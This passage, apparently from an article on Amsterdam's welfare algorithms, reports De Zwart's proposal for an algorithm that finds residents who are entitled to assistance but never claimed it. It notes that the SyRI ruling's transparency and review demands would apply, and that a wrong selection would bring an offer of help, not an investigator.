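Even a full correction reaches only people who once applied. De Zwart asks why Amsterdam does not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to assistance but have never claimed it. Such an algorithm would also have to link a lot of personal data, so the SyRI judges' demands for openness and independent review would apply to it. But its mistakes would do less harm, because a wrongly selected person would receive an unnecessary offer of help instead of a visit from an investigator. The city would have to send an outreach worker to make the offer to people without an address.
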